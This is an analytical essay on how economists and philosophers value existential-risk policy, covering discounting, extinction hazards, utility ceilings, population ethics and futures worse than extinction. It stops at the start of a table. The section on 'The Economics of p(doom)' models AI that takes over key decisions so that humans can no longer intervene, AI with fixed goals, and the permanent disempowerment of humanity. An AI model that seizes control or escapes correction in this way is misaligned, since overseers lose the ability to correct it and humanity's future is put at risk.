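# Expected discounted welfare and option value as objectives for existential-risk policy

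## What are the two ways of judging existential-risk policy?

Existential-risk policy deals with threats to the whole future of humanity, such as large asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It costs money now, and most of any benefits would come after everyone alive today has died. Economists and philosophers have two main ways of judging how much of it is worthwhile. One is expected discounted welfare, which is the probability-weighted sum of welfare over all possible futures, with later welfare multiplied by a discount factor. The other is option value, which is the gain from being able to choose later, with more knowledge, instead of committing now. On this view, survival matters because people who survive can still decide what sort of future to have, and perhaps escape a bad one.

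Expected discounted welfare comes from welfare economics, where Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on how much a nation should save became the model for weighing one generation's welfare against another's. Option-value reasoning began in economic research of the 1960s and 1970s on irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a wilderness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to the survival of humanity in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

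### An asteroid survey

Astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids near Earth. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, cite an estimate that a survey to find almost all the remaining ones more than ten kilometres across would cost at most another $1.2 billion. They put the chance that such an asteroid will hit Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. They also assume that an impact would have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Multiplying these figures implies that the survey would lower the probability of extinction by about 3 in a trillion. Should a government pay for the survey?

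An official who judges by expected welfare multiplies that small probability by the value of everything extinction would destroy. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that at least 10²⁴ people (a trillion trillion) are still to come, which assumes some chance of space settlement or conscious software. On that estimate, the survey saves more than three trillion lives in expectation. Their most restricted estimate counts only life on Earth and puts the number of future people at 10¹⁴, in which case the survey saves about 330 lives in expectation. The same $1.2 billion spent on bednets against malaria would save 300,000 lives, at their figure of roughly $4,000 a life. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many future people there will be and how much each of them counts.

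An official who goes by option value considers instead what later generations could still decide. If the asteroid hits and humanity dies out, nobody will be left to act on anything people might have learned later about ethics or about how the future was turning out. If humanity survives, the people of the next century can look at their world and carry on, change course or, in the extreme case, stop. Because extinction would permanently remove that choice, the official has a reason to favour the survey without first being confident that the future will be good. But to choose between the survey and the bednets, the official still has to say how much keeping the choice open is worth.

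### The welfare formula

In symbols, expected discounted welfare is

**W = E [ Σ βᵗ × Nₜ × uₜ ]**

Here t is the number of years from now, starting at zero, and Σ means adding up over all years. Nₜ is the number of people alive in year t and uₜ is their average welfare, so Nₜ × uₜ is total human welfare in that year. The discount factor β is a number between zero and one, and βᵗ is the weight on welfare in year t. If β equals one, every year counts the same. E stands for expectation, which is the average of the sum over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The best policy is the one with the highest W.

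Greaves's survey *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017) gives the same expression in continuous time and reports that the vast majority of the literature on discounting uses it. Because the expression uses an average, it ignores inequality between people alive at the same time. It also ignores animals.

Extinction makes Nₜ zero in every later year, so those years add nothing to the sum. Economic models of dangerous technology rely on this convention or something close to it. For instance, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets the value of the future at zero after a civilisation-ending event to calculate the value of a one-year pause in science. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares total welfare with and without a form of AI that might cause human extinction.

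### Why later welfare might count for less

There are two different reasons to set β below one. The first is pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, illustrate it with two lives identical except for their dates. At a rate of 2% a year, a life starting 35 years from now counts for half as much as one starting today.

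The extinction hazard is the probability per year that humanity dies out, given that it has survived so far. If the hazard is a steady h, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. Multiplying welfare in year t by that chance has the same mathematical form as discounting it, but the smaller weight reflects only the chance that later people will never exist. If they do exist, their welfare counts fully. Greaves points out that the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, uses a discount of this kind. Its rate of 0.1% a year implies roughly a one-in-ten chance of extinction over a century. An analyst can put the hazard into β or leave it inside the expectation E, but doing both counts it twice.

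The two rates have very different effects. Suppose that ten billion people live at a steady level of welfare for as long as humanity lasts. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and no pure time preference, the weights on all the years add up to 1,000, so the whole future is worth a thousand years of welfare at the present level. Adding 2% of pure time preference cuts the total to about 49 years. Even if the asteroid survey delivered all of its protection at once, it would be worth about 33 years of one person's life without pure time preference and fewer than two with it. On either figure, the bednets are worth far more. The trillions of lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate therefore depend on both a refusal to discount for time and a real chance that the hazard will fall a very long way.

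People have long disputed whether pure time preference is defensible. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible", and Chichilnisky and her colleagues regard it as discrimination by date of birth. Greaves reports a further argument, in which Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected either way. Yet someone with a high enough rate of pure time preference has to call her living in the next century the worse outcome.

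On the other side, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference the present generation might have to save more than two thirds of its income for later generations. Greaves thinks this objection is stronger than the familiar one that utilitarianism demands too much of the rich, because here the sacrifice would benefit people who are already better off than those making it. Opponents of pure time preference reply that the sacrifice is smaller if the value of extra consumption falls faster, as people grow richer, than Arrow assumed. Defenders also point out that an undiscounted sum over an infinite future may have no definite value. This mathematical difficulty is real, but it justifies very little discounting in practice because, as the economist Partha Dasgupta observed, an arbitrarily small positive rate is enough to remove it.

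Discounting for the extinction hazard does not raise the same moral dispute, but it complicates policy analysis. Chichilnisky and her colleagues base their case for it on background dangers such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, and they assume that human action has a negligible effect on the hazard. Existential-risk policy, however, is meant to change the hazard. Lowering it raises the probability that people will be alive in each later year, so the analyst has to recalculate the discount weights for each policy. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines how the incentive to prevent extinction changes when extinction risk is itself a source of impatience.

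Extinction would still be a major loss under a high discount rate, because it would kill everyone alive at the time. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophe does not depend on longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes. They think a democratic government should not use the longtermist argument, because it would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now living.

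### Discounting money is something else

Most of the discount rates in public debate apply to consumption. Economists usually derive them from the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is the discount rate on welfare itself, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses its value as people get richer. If our descendants are richer than we are, an extra dollar will do less for them than for us, which is a reason to discount the dollar even if their welfare counts as much as ours.

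The Stern Review discounted consumption at 1.4% a year, of which only 0.1 percentage points came from discounting welfare, for the risk of extinction, and the other 1.3 came from expected growth. The climate economist William Nordhaus used about 5%. Avoiding a million dollars of damage a century from now is worth roughly $250,000 today at Stern's rate, but only about $7,000 at Nordhaus's. Greaves attributes almost all of their disagreement over how much action on climate change is worthwhile to this difference in rates. Chichilnisky and colleagues note that the rate can even be negative if climate change leaves later people so poor that an extra dollar would do more for them than for us.

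None of this applies directly to extinction. Although growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to the person who receives it, it does not make that person's life less valuable. The Ramsey equation is also a rule for small changes to a future that happens regardless, and extinction is not a small change. An analyst who wants to value survival therefore has to use W directly.

### What counts as zero

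In most uses of the formula, it isn't necessary to define what a welfare level of zero means. Adding the same constant to everyone's yearly welfare changes W by that constant times the expected discounted number of years that people live. If every policy being compared leads to the same population, W changes by the same amount for all of them and their ranking stays the same. But a policy that changes the chance of extinction changes the expected population, so the choice of zero can reverse the ranking.

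A life not worth living is one whose total welfare is below zero for the person who lives it. A terrible year or even decade need not make a life not worth living, because the whole life counts. The neutral level is the level of lifetime welfare at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. Many writers set this level at zero. Chichilnisky and colleagues, for example, give non-existence a utility of zero and take that as the neutral level. Others set it higher, and on their view a life can be just worth living for the person who has it and still make the world slightly worse.

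On the total view of population ethics, an outcome's goodness is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Studies of discounting usually take population size as given, which lets researchers stay neutral on the total view. Greaves warns that using the same formula to compare populations of different sizes commits one to that view, and the most extreme such comparison is between a world with people and a world without them. In a separate paper, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) says it is less clear what a "person-affecting" view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, implies about the badness of extinction. She adds that people who very strongly prioritize relieving suffering over creating happiness are less likely to think extinction is bad.

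Even on the total view, extinction is a loss only if the lives it prevents would on balance have been good. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assume that people on average have lives of significantly positive welfare. If average welfare were below zero, the three trillion extra lives in the asteroid example would count as a harm rather than a benefit.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's classification includes a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, and one that reaches the height of its technological powers and then permanently misuses them. Greaves's 2023 paper gives more concrete examples, including a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level forever, climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support,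 and a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the whole world. If humans gradually evolved into another species with minds at least as rich as ours, neither Bostrom nor Greaves would count the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a catastrophe in itself.

These cases give very different results in the welfare formula. After extinction, population is zero and so is every later term. A remnant surviving at subsistence level has a small population with low welfare, which may still add something to W. Under a permanent world dictatorship, the population might be enormous, and the sign of each term would depend on whether its subjects had lives worth living. In terms of option value, however, the dictatorship resembles extinction. A regime that nobody can ever remove is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot change, and it rules out later choices much as extinction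 does.

Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, though he allows that some might be relatively benign under certain theories of value. He also accepts that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. The official with the asteroid survey could ignore the possibility of a beneficial catastrophe as long as survival would bring either a good future or a chance to choose one, but not if survival could lead to something worse than extinction.

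## How do expected-welfare models price the risk of extinction?

Most economic models of existential risk give extinction a value of zero and assume that survivors' lives are always worth more than that, which rules out a future worse than extinction. The models therefore value a risk by the welfare people would lose by dying out. This loss depends on how heavily later years are discounted and how much a year of life is worth compared with extra consumption.

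### The hazard as a discount rate

Without pure time preference, a constant extinction hazard h gives all future years a combined weight of 1/h, so raising the hazard from 0.1% to 1% a year cuts the value of the future from 1,000 years of present welfare to 100. Chichilnisky and colleagues derive this weighting by imagining an impartial person who must choose a policy before learning which member of the human race they will be. In a finite population, a fair lottery would give this person the same chance of being anyone. No such lottery exists for an endless series of generations, because equal chances for infinitely many people cannot add up to one. They therefore equalise each person's chance on the condition that humanity survives until that person's generation. Somebody whose generation has a 90% probability of existing then gets 90% of the weight of somebody alive today.

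Chichilnisky and her co-authors prove that a sum of welfare weighted in this way is a coherent objective if three conditions hold. Individual welfare must have both a ceiling and a floor. Never existing must have a single fixed level of welfare, which they set at zero. The total population, counting each generation in proportion to its chance of existing, must stay below some fixed limit. This last condition can easily fail. If the hazard is 0.1% a year and the population grows by 1% a year for ever, the expected number of people alive rises every year and the total has no limit.

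Welfare needs a ceiling because of an old puzzle about gambling. Without one, a lottery could offer a one-in-two chance of 2 units of welfare, a one-in-four chance of 4, a one-in-eight chance of 8, and so on. Each prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and a planner who maximised expected welfare would give up any finite good for a ticket. A floor prevents the same problem with losses. The floor can be below zero, so the theorem also covers lives not worth living.

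Chichilnisky objected in 1996 that any discounted sum amounts to a "dictatorship of the present". Once such a sum favours one future over another, no change that affects only sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. The 2020 paper describes a mixed criterion, which puts some weight on the discounted sum and the rest on welfare in the infinitely long run. The weight on the long run can be read as the probability that humanity never dies out. That probability is zero under a constant extinction hazard, so assuming such a hazard rules out lasting safety before any policies are compared.

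### Why a higher hazard can weaken the case for lowering it

Growiec and Prettner ask whether the risk of dying along with everyone else makes people more impatient than the risk of dying individually. In their model, each person has a fixed chance m of dying in any period, and humanity has a fixed chance M of dying out. A purely selfish person discounts for both risks, by a factor of (1 − M) × (1 − m) per period, because it makes no difference to them who else dies. If births just replace deaths, someone who cares about their descendants as much as about themselves discounts only for extinction, by a factor of 1 − M, because children can make up for individual deaths but extinction leaves no children.

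A higher extinction hazard therefore makes everyone in the model less willing to pay for later benefits. The probability that anyone will be alive to benefit from a project that pays off in fifty years is 95% if the hazard is 0.1% a year, 61% if it is 1% and 36% if it is 2%. People also become less willing to pay for projects that would protect humanity, which is the paradox in the paper's title. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps to explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes, though they do not test the suggestion against people's actual behavior.

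They also allow an exception for measures that people believe will lower the hazard. This exception is large because it covers existential-risk policy itself. The paradox applies more naturally to investments that don't affect the hazard, such as new schools or railways, whose benefits extinction would cut short.

A high background risk can reduce the value of protection even when everyone agrees that the protection works, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r. The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if r is 20%, but 999 if r is 0.1%.

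Suppose a policy cuts this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in each later century at r. It raises the chance of getting through this century by f × r. If one century is worth v, getting through is worth v/r, which counts this century and everything that may follow. The policy is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, because the larger risk leaves a proportionally shorter future to save. A policy that instead removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a 2% risk.

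Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to existential-risk policy by letting the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries from now, or to the square of that number. With a 20% risk per century, a policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value in the proportional case and 4.5 times its value in the squared case. With a 0.2% risk, the same policy is worth 50 and about 50,000 times the present century's value. If every century has the same value and the risk is 20%, even a policy that cuts the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths of a century.

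Reducing extinction risk can still be extremely valuable under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth only about 2.8 centuries. So people who think humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger is astronomically valuable also have to believe that the danger will soon pass. Thorstad thinks the evidence for that belief is weak.

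His argument would still justify a very large budget for ordinary existential-risk policy, since a tenth of a century is ten years of life for everyone on Earth. But it undermines the case for projects with a minute chance of success. In a world of eight billion people, reducing this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth less than one year of one person's life.

### How much risk wealth can justify

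So far the only benefit in question has been survival. New technologies may also make people richer while exposing them to a risk of extinction, and to weigh one against the other an economist needs a function that turns consumption into welfare. A common choice is

**u(c) = a − 1/c**

Here c is consumption per person and u is welfare per year. The formula assumes a risk aversion of 2, so when consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 2%. The constant a sets the value of being alive at all, and so determines how large a loss extinction would be.

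Economists can estimate a from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Shulman and Thornley report that in 2021 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, meaning that Americans would pay about that much in total for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. Spread over forty remaining years, this is about $300,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average American consumes. If present consumption is set to 1, the marginal welfare of consumption is also 1, so a year of life worth six years' consumption has a welfare of 6. Welfare at present consumption is a − 1, so a is 7.

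Suppose a technology would make everyone richer at once, but with a probability p of killing them all. If the alternative is to stay at the present welfare level of 6 for ever, the gamble is worth taking as long as (1 − p) times the new level is more than 6. Welfare stays below 7 however large c becomes, so no amount of wealth justifies a one-off risk of 1 in 7 (about 14%) or more.

With a risk aversion of 1, the utility function is logarithmic. If a year of life is again worth six years' consumption, the function is u(c) = 6 + ln c, which rises more and more slowly but without limit.

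| Consumption compared with today | Welfare with risk aversion of 2 | Highest acceptable risk | Welfare with logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 6.5 | 8% | 6.7 | 10% |
| 10 times | 6.9 | 13% | 8.3 | 28% |
| 1,000 times | 6.999 | 14% | 12.9 | 54% |
| 1 million times | 6.999999 | 14% | 19.8 | 70% |
| Unlimited | 7 | 14% | unlimited | any risk below 100% |

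The two functions give similar answers for a doubling of income. They diverge for increases that nobody has experienced, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle which is right. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites empirical estimates of risk aversion, most of them above 1, which would mean there is a ceiling. But these estimates come from how people treat ordinary variations in income. Using them to value a thousandfold increase assumes that the curve keeps the same shape far outside the range anyone has measured.

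Logarithmic utility also violates the first condition of Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern's theorem, because it has no upper bound. The utility function with a risk aversion of 2 has the upper bound that the condition requires but lacks the lower one, and it becomes negative when consumption falls below a seventh of its present level.

### Weighing growth from AI against extinction

The economist Charles Jones used functions of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) to compare faster growth from AI with a one-off risk of human extinction. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, he found that the gamble can be worth taking if welfare has no upper limit. When risk aversion is above 1, by contrast, "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable". Jones also considered the possibility that AI would cure diseases and reduce mortality, which makes the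 gamble more attractive whatever the shape of the function.

The seven-unit example shows why. Additional years of life can keep adding to total welfare even after welfare per year reaches its ceiling. For someone who counts only their own life and does not discount, unlimited wealth and a doubled lifespan raise the total from 6 to 14 for each year they would otherwise have had. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 14% to 57%. Someone who cares about all generations equally gains much less from longer lives, since new people would have replaced those who died.

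*The Economics of p(doom)*, also by Growiec and Prettner, extends the comparison to extinctions that come after a delay. It considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over the main decisions, after which humans can no longer interfere. Without a takeover, consumption grows at 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction; a takeover raises growth to between 5% and 40% a year. In the paper's main case, with a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after the takeover, a planner who maximises discounted welfare accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage prints this as 0.0028%, but the table and the paper's summary both give 0.28%.) The planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover.

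These two results express the same trade-off. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the time after year 196 carries about 0.28% of the total weight, so losing all of it reduces expected welfare by as much as a 0.28% chance of losing everything immediately.

The planner is even stricter about a persistent risk. If the annual hazard rises with consumption towards an upper limit, the planner tolerates it only if that limit is below about 1 in 11,000. With logarithmic utility, the thresholds are far higher, at 45% for the immediate risk and 1.7% a year for the limit on the persistent one.

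Patience can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on the utility function, although the paper's commentary describes only one of these effects. With logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable immediate risk from 34% to 88%, because a patient planner cares more about the enormous wealth of the distant future. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because welfare will eventually get close to its ceiling with or without the AI, and a patient planner gains little from getting there sooner.

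The very low figure of 0.28% depends on how the paper scales consumption as well as on the ceiling. The paper measures consumption in multiples of subsistence and sets welfare to zero at subsistence. It does not print the multiple for present consumption, but its results imply about 47,000, which would follow from entering yearly consumption in dollars and treating one dollar a year as subsistence. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this multiple makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. For an American who consumes $50,000 a year, that is more than $20 million for one year of life, well above the value the Department of Transportation puts on a whole life.

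If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, and growth and the discount rate stay the same, the paper's formulas give very different results. The last two columns below come from this recalculation, not from the paper.

| Risk aversion | Acceptable immediate risk in the paper | Years' consumption that a year of life is worth in the paper | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
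| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Higher risk aversion still makes the planner more cautious, but by a factor of about seven between the top and bottom rows instead of about 40,000. According to the paper, the heads of AI companies have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%. A limit of 0.28% rules out development at any probability in that range, whereas a limit of 16% falls within it. The conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion would almost never build such an AI therefore depends heavily on where the paper sets the zero.

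It also assumes that growth speeds up only if humans give up control. The paper argues that slow human decisions would hold back an otherwise automated economy. If AI could bring most of the growth with people still in charge, the gamble would offer much less in return for the risk.

The paper's figures for what society should pay to remove the risk are more robust. They assume logarithmic utility, which makes extinction less bad relative to growth than in the main case. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This falls only to about 80% if a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Because the economy is growing by 30% a year, giving up seven eighths of consumption sets people back about seven years, after which they regain today's standard of living and keep getting richer. People would still be desperately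 poor for the first few years, and it is difficult to imagine an actual government imposing this.

The planner would pay a quarter of consumption every year to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction combined with a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later. The paper links this case to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is below 0.01%, and concludes that even on his view society should pay at least a tenth of its consumption. But these chances of extinction assume that AI has already taken over. The paper's illustration of LeCun's view puts the probability of a takeover at only 0.5%, so somebody who shared that view today would pay far less.

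Jones asks a similar question in a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. Actual spending is tiny compared with any of these amounts. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes an estimate of about $50 million worldwide for 2020.

### Counting only the next decade

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these difficulties by asking what a government should pay to protect its own citizens over the next ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

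Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the United States that includes vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Published budgets and their own allowances add up to about $320 billion over the decade, which they round up to a maximum of $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, which roughly halves it to $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who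 are already alive.

The package therefore passes the test even with a deliberately unfavourable value per life and discount rate. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

They cannot measure how far the package would reduce the risk. They estimate 0.1 percentage points, arguing that in a thousand imagined worlds that all fit our present evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their cautious figures, it would break even at about 0.06 points, so their conclusion holds unless 0.1 is a large overestimate.

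The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it does not depend on predicting an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic on that scale by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than they expect the measures to cost.

Thorstad's argument about background risk hardly affects this case, because most of the benefit goes to people who are alive now and does not depend on humanity surviving many more centuries. The shape of the utility function doesn't matter much either, because the package changes an American's chance of death by about 5 in 10,000, close to the small risks from which economists derive the value of a statistical life. The same method would be unreliable for a 10% risk of extinction, because at $7 million per life it would put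 the price of avoiding that risk at $700,000 per person, which most people could not pay.

### What the models assume about bad futures and learning

Each of these calculations also depends on what happens to people who survive, and on whether anyone can revise the decision later.

| Model | Value of extinction | Can survivors' welfare fall below zero? | Can the planner learn and change course? |
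|---|---|---|---|
| Chichilnisky and colleagues | Zero for people who never exist | Yes, down to a fixed floor | The objective allows it, but the paper models no learning about the future |
| Growiec and Prettner | Zero after extinction | The paper leaves the welfare function open | No, the hazard is constant, though people may revise their beliefs about it |
| *High risk, low reward* | Zero after extinction | No, every century has positive value | No, there is a single action now |
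| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Zero | No, by assumption | No, there is a single choice about AI |
| Shulman and Thornley | No separate value, only the deaths | No, every life saved is a benefit | No, there is one ten-year package |

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern allow for lives with welfare below zero, but they treat the extinction hazard as outside human control, so their planner never has to choose between extinction and a survival that might turn out badly. They derive their welfare measure from choices in decision trees, where later choices can depend on what has happened since. Their objective is therefore compatible with a plan that adapts to new information, but they do not work out how much such a plan would be worth.

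*The Economics of p(doom)* comes closest to valuing the ability to change course. It distinguishes AI that keeps correcting its goals as people learn more from AI whose goals are fixed at the takeover. In the main case, if fixed goals would lead to extinction after fifty years, the planner accepts at most a 1.2% chance that the AI's goals are fixed. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, that maximum is about 68%, largely because at a 3% discount rate everything after the fiftieth year carries less than a quarter of the total weight. In both cases, the AI has the capacity to correct mistakes, and the model represents that capacity as a probability. The planner chooses once, before learning anything, and cannot reverse the choice.

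The paper requires consumption never to fall below subsistence so that welfare can't go negative, which it says is essential because welfare drops to zero at death. Yet its description of AI catastrophe includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and one of its routes to catastrophe involves people suffering physically or mentally in a dystopia under AI rule. The calculations give all of these outcomes the same value as extinction, so a world in which billions of people lived in misery would count as zero.

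## What changes when some futures are worse than extinction?

If billions of people live in misery, their welfare is negative and every year of it lowers the sum W. When such futures are bad enough or likely enough, the expected value of survival falls below zero, and extinction, which has a value of zero, ranks above it. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, notes that one definition of existential catastrophe obscures this possibility. If the term means any event that destroys a large part of the future's expected value, preventing one is good by definition, but whether preventing extinction is good depends on what would happen if humanity survived.

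### A future that locks in after fifty years

Suppose humanity's total welfare is +1 a year for the next 50 years. The world then locks in permanently at either +1 or −3 a year, with equal probability, and later people cannot improve or leave the bad future. Expected welfare is therefore −1 a year from year 50 onward.

If r is the yearly discount rate on welfare, the weight on welfare 50 years from now is e^(−50r). The first 50 years are worth (1 − e^(−50r))/r, and all the later years together are worth −e^(−50r)/r. Survival is therefore worth

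**W = (1 − 2e^(−50r)) / r**

compared with zero for extinction today. The sign changes when the weight on year 50 is exactly one half, at a discount rate of about 1.4%.

| Discount rate | Value of survival | Highest chance of the bad future at which survival is still at least as good as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −902 | 26% |
| 0.5% | −112 | 32% |
| 1.4% | close to 0 | 50% |
| 2% | +13 | 68% |
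| 3% | +18 | 100% |

When every year of survival has positive value, a higher discount rate makes survival worth less. Here a higher rate favours survival, because the good years come first and discounting shrinks the later misery more. At 3%, survival ranks above extinction even if the bad future is certain. If the order were reversed, with 50 years at −1 followed by +1 for ever, every sign in the middle column would flip, and a high discount rate would favour extinction.

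It matters what the discount rate stands for. If it is pure time preference, the people in the bad future suffer just as much and for just as long, but the planner cares less about them. Anyone who thinks a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant should not be reassured by the lower rows of the table. If the rate is an extinction hazard, the bad future is likely to be shorter. But then a policy that permanently lowered the hazard from 2% to 0.5% a year would reduce the value of survival from +13 to −112, because it would prolong the bad future as well as the good one.

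This problem doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes, which counts only deaths in the next decade, but it does affect the far larger benefits that longtermists claim.

### Poverty and the zero point

Whether a future counts as bad also depends on where a model sets zero utility. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses the utility function with a ceiling of 7, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average, about $40,000 a year. In this model, a whole life spent on less than a seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year, therefore counts as not worth living.

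Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. Living standards in those countries are not much higher than what most people have had for most of history. At a fiftieth of American consumption, the formula gives 7 − 50 = −43, so one year of such a life would cancel out more than seven years of an average American's life. Taken literally, the formula implies that most people who have ever lived would have been better off never existing, and that a nuclear war that left a few survivors at subsistence level would be much worse than one that killed everybody.

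This conclusion about poverty is doubtful, because what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death fixes the utility curve at only one point. The curve's shape far below that point depends entirely on the assumed risk aversion of 2. The logarithmic function 6 + ln c fits the same evidence, but it gives a utility of about +2 at a fiftieth of American consumption and reaches zero only at about $100 a year. With a risk aversion of 3, utility reaches zero at about $11,000 a year.

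The formula also conflicts with how people behave. It implies that somebody on $2,000 a year should welcome any risk of death, whereas poor people try hard to stay alive. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least that year's consumption, because a person who dies loses the consumption too. Jones's own function breaks this rule when consumption is below two sevenths of the American level. That does no harm in his paper, which deals with people growing richer than today's Americans, but it matters a great deal when the same function is used to value a civilisation after a collapse.

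*The Economics of p(doom)* avoids the problem by setting welfare to zero at subsistence and keeping consumption above that level. But if welfare depends only on consumption, every possible life then counts as worth living, including that of a well-fed prisoner who is tortured daily. A model meant to cover dystopias also needs some measure of pain, fear and captivity.

### When the worst cases take over the sum

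A further difficulty with Jones's curve is that welfare has no lower bound, because 1/c grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman built on this property in a result about catastrophic climate change that he called the "dismal theorem".

In a simplified version, consumption will fall to half its present level with a probability of one half, to a quarter with a probability of one quarter, to an eighth with a probability of one eighth, and so on without end. Each possibility lowers expected welfare by one unit, so expected welfare is minus infinity. The value of an extra dollar rises even faster as consumption falls. It is 4 times today's value when consumption has halved and 16 times when it has fallen to a quarter. The expected value of delivering one more dollar to the future is therefore infinite too, and a planner would give up almost everything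 today to guarantee it.

Weitzman thought that probabilities could fall this slowly. Scientists have limited data for estimating how the climate will respond, so they are unsure about both the average outcome and how widely outcomes might vary. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extreme results are much more likely than under a bell curve. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra dollar can then rise faster than the probability of ruin falls.

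Most replies limit either how bad the losses can be or how likely they are. Weitzman capped the loss with a parameter resembling the value of a statistical life for the whole of civilisation, which makes the answer finite but highly sensitive to the cap. William Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including a value of consumption that rises without limit as people approach destitution. Robert Pindyck showed that if that value has a ceiling, a fat-tailed risk need not justify more spending than a thin-tailed one. Other economists limit the probabilities, for example by assuming a maximum possible temperature rise.

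A lower limit on consumption keeps expected welfare from being infinitely negative, but its sign can depend on where the limit is set. In the simplified version, Jones's function gives an expected welfare of about +0.4 if consumption cannot fall below a fiftieth of today's level, and about −0.6 if it can fall to a hundredth. Death sets a natural limit, since people who consume almost nothing soon die and their welfare is then zero. That limits the harm from deprivation, but not how bad life could be for people who are kept alive.

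A floor under each person's welfare also doesn't limit how many people suffer. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a vastly greater scale than any so far. A large enough population could suffer on that scale even if no one were worse off than the unhappiest people in history.

### How population ethics changes the sign

Even people who agree on every fact about a future can disagree about whether it is better than extinction. For example, they might disagree about a future in which nine people in ten have a lifetime welfare of +50 and the tenth has −100.

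| View | Rule for each life | Value of the future per person |
|---|---|---|
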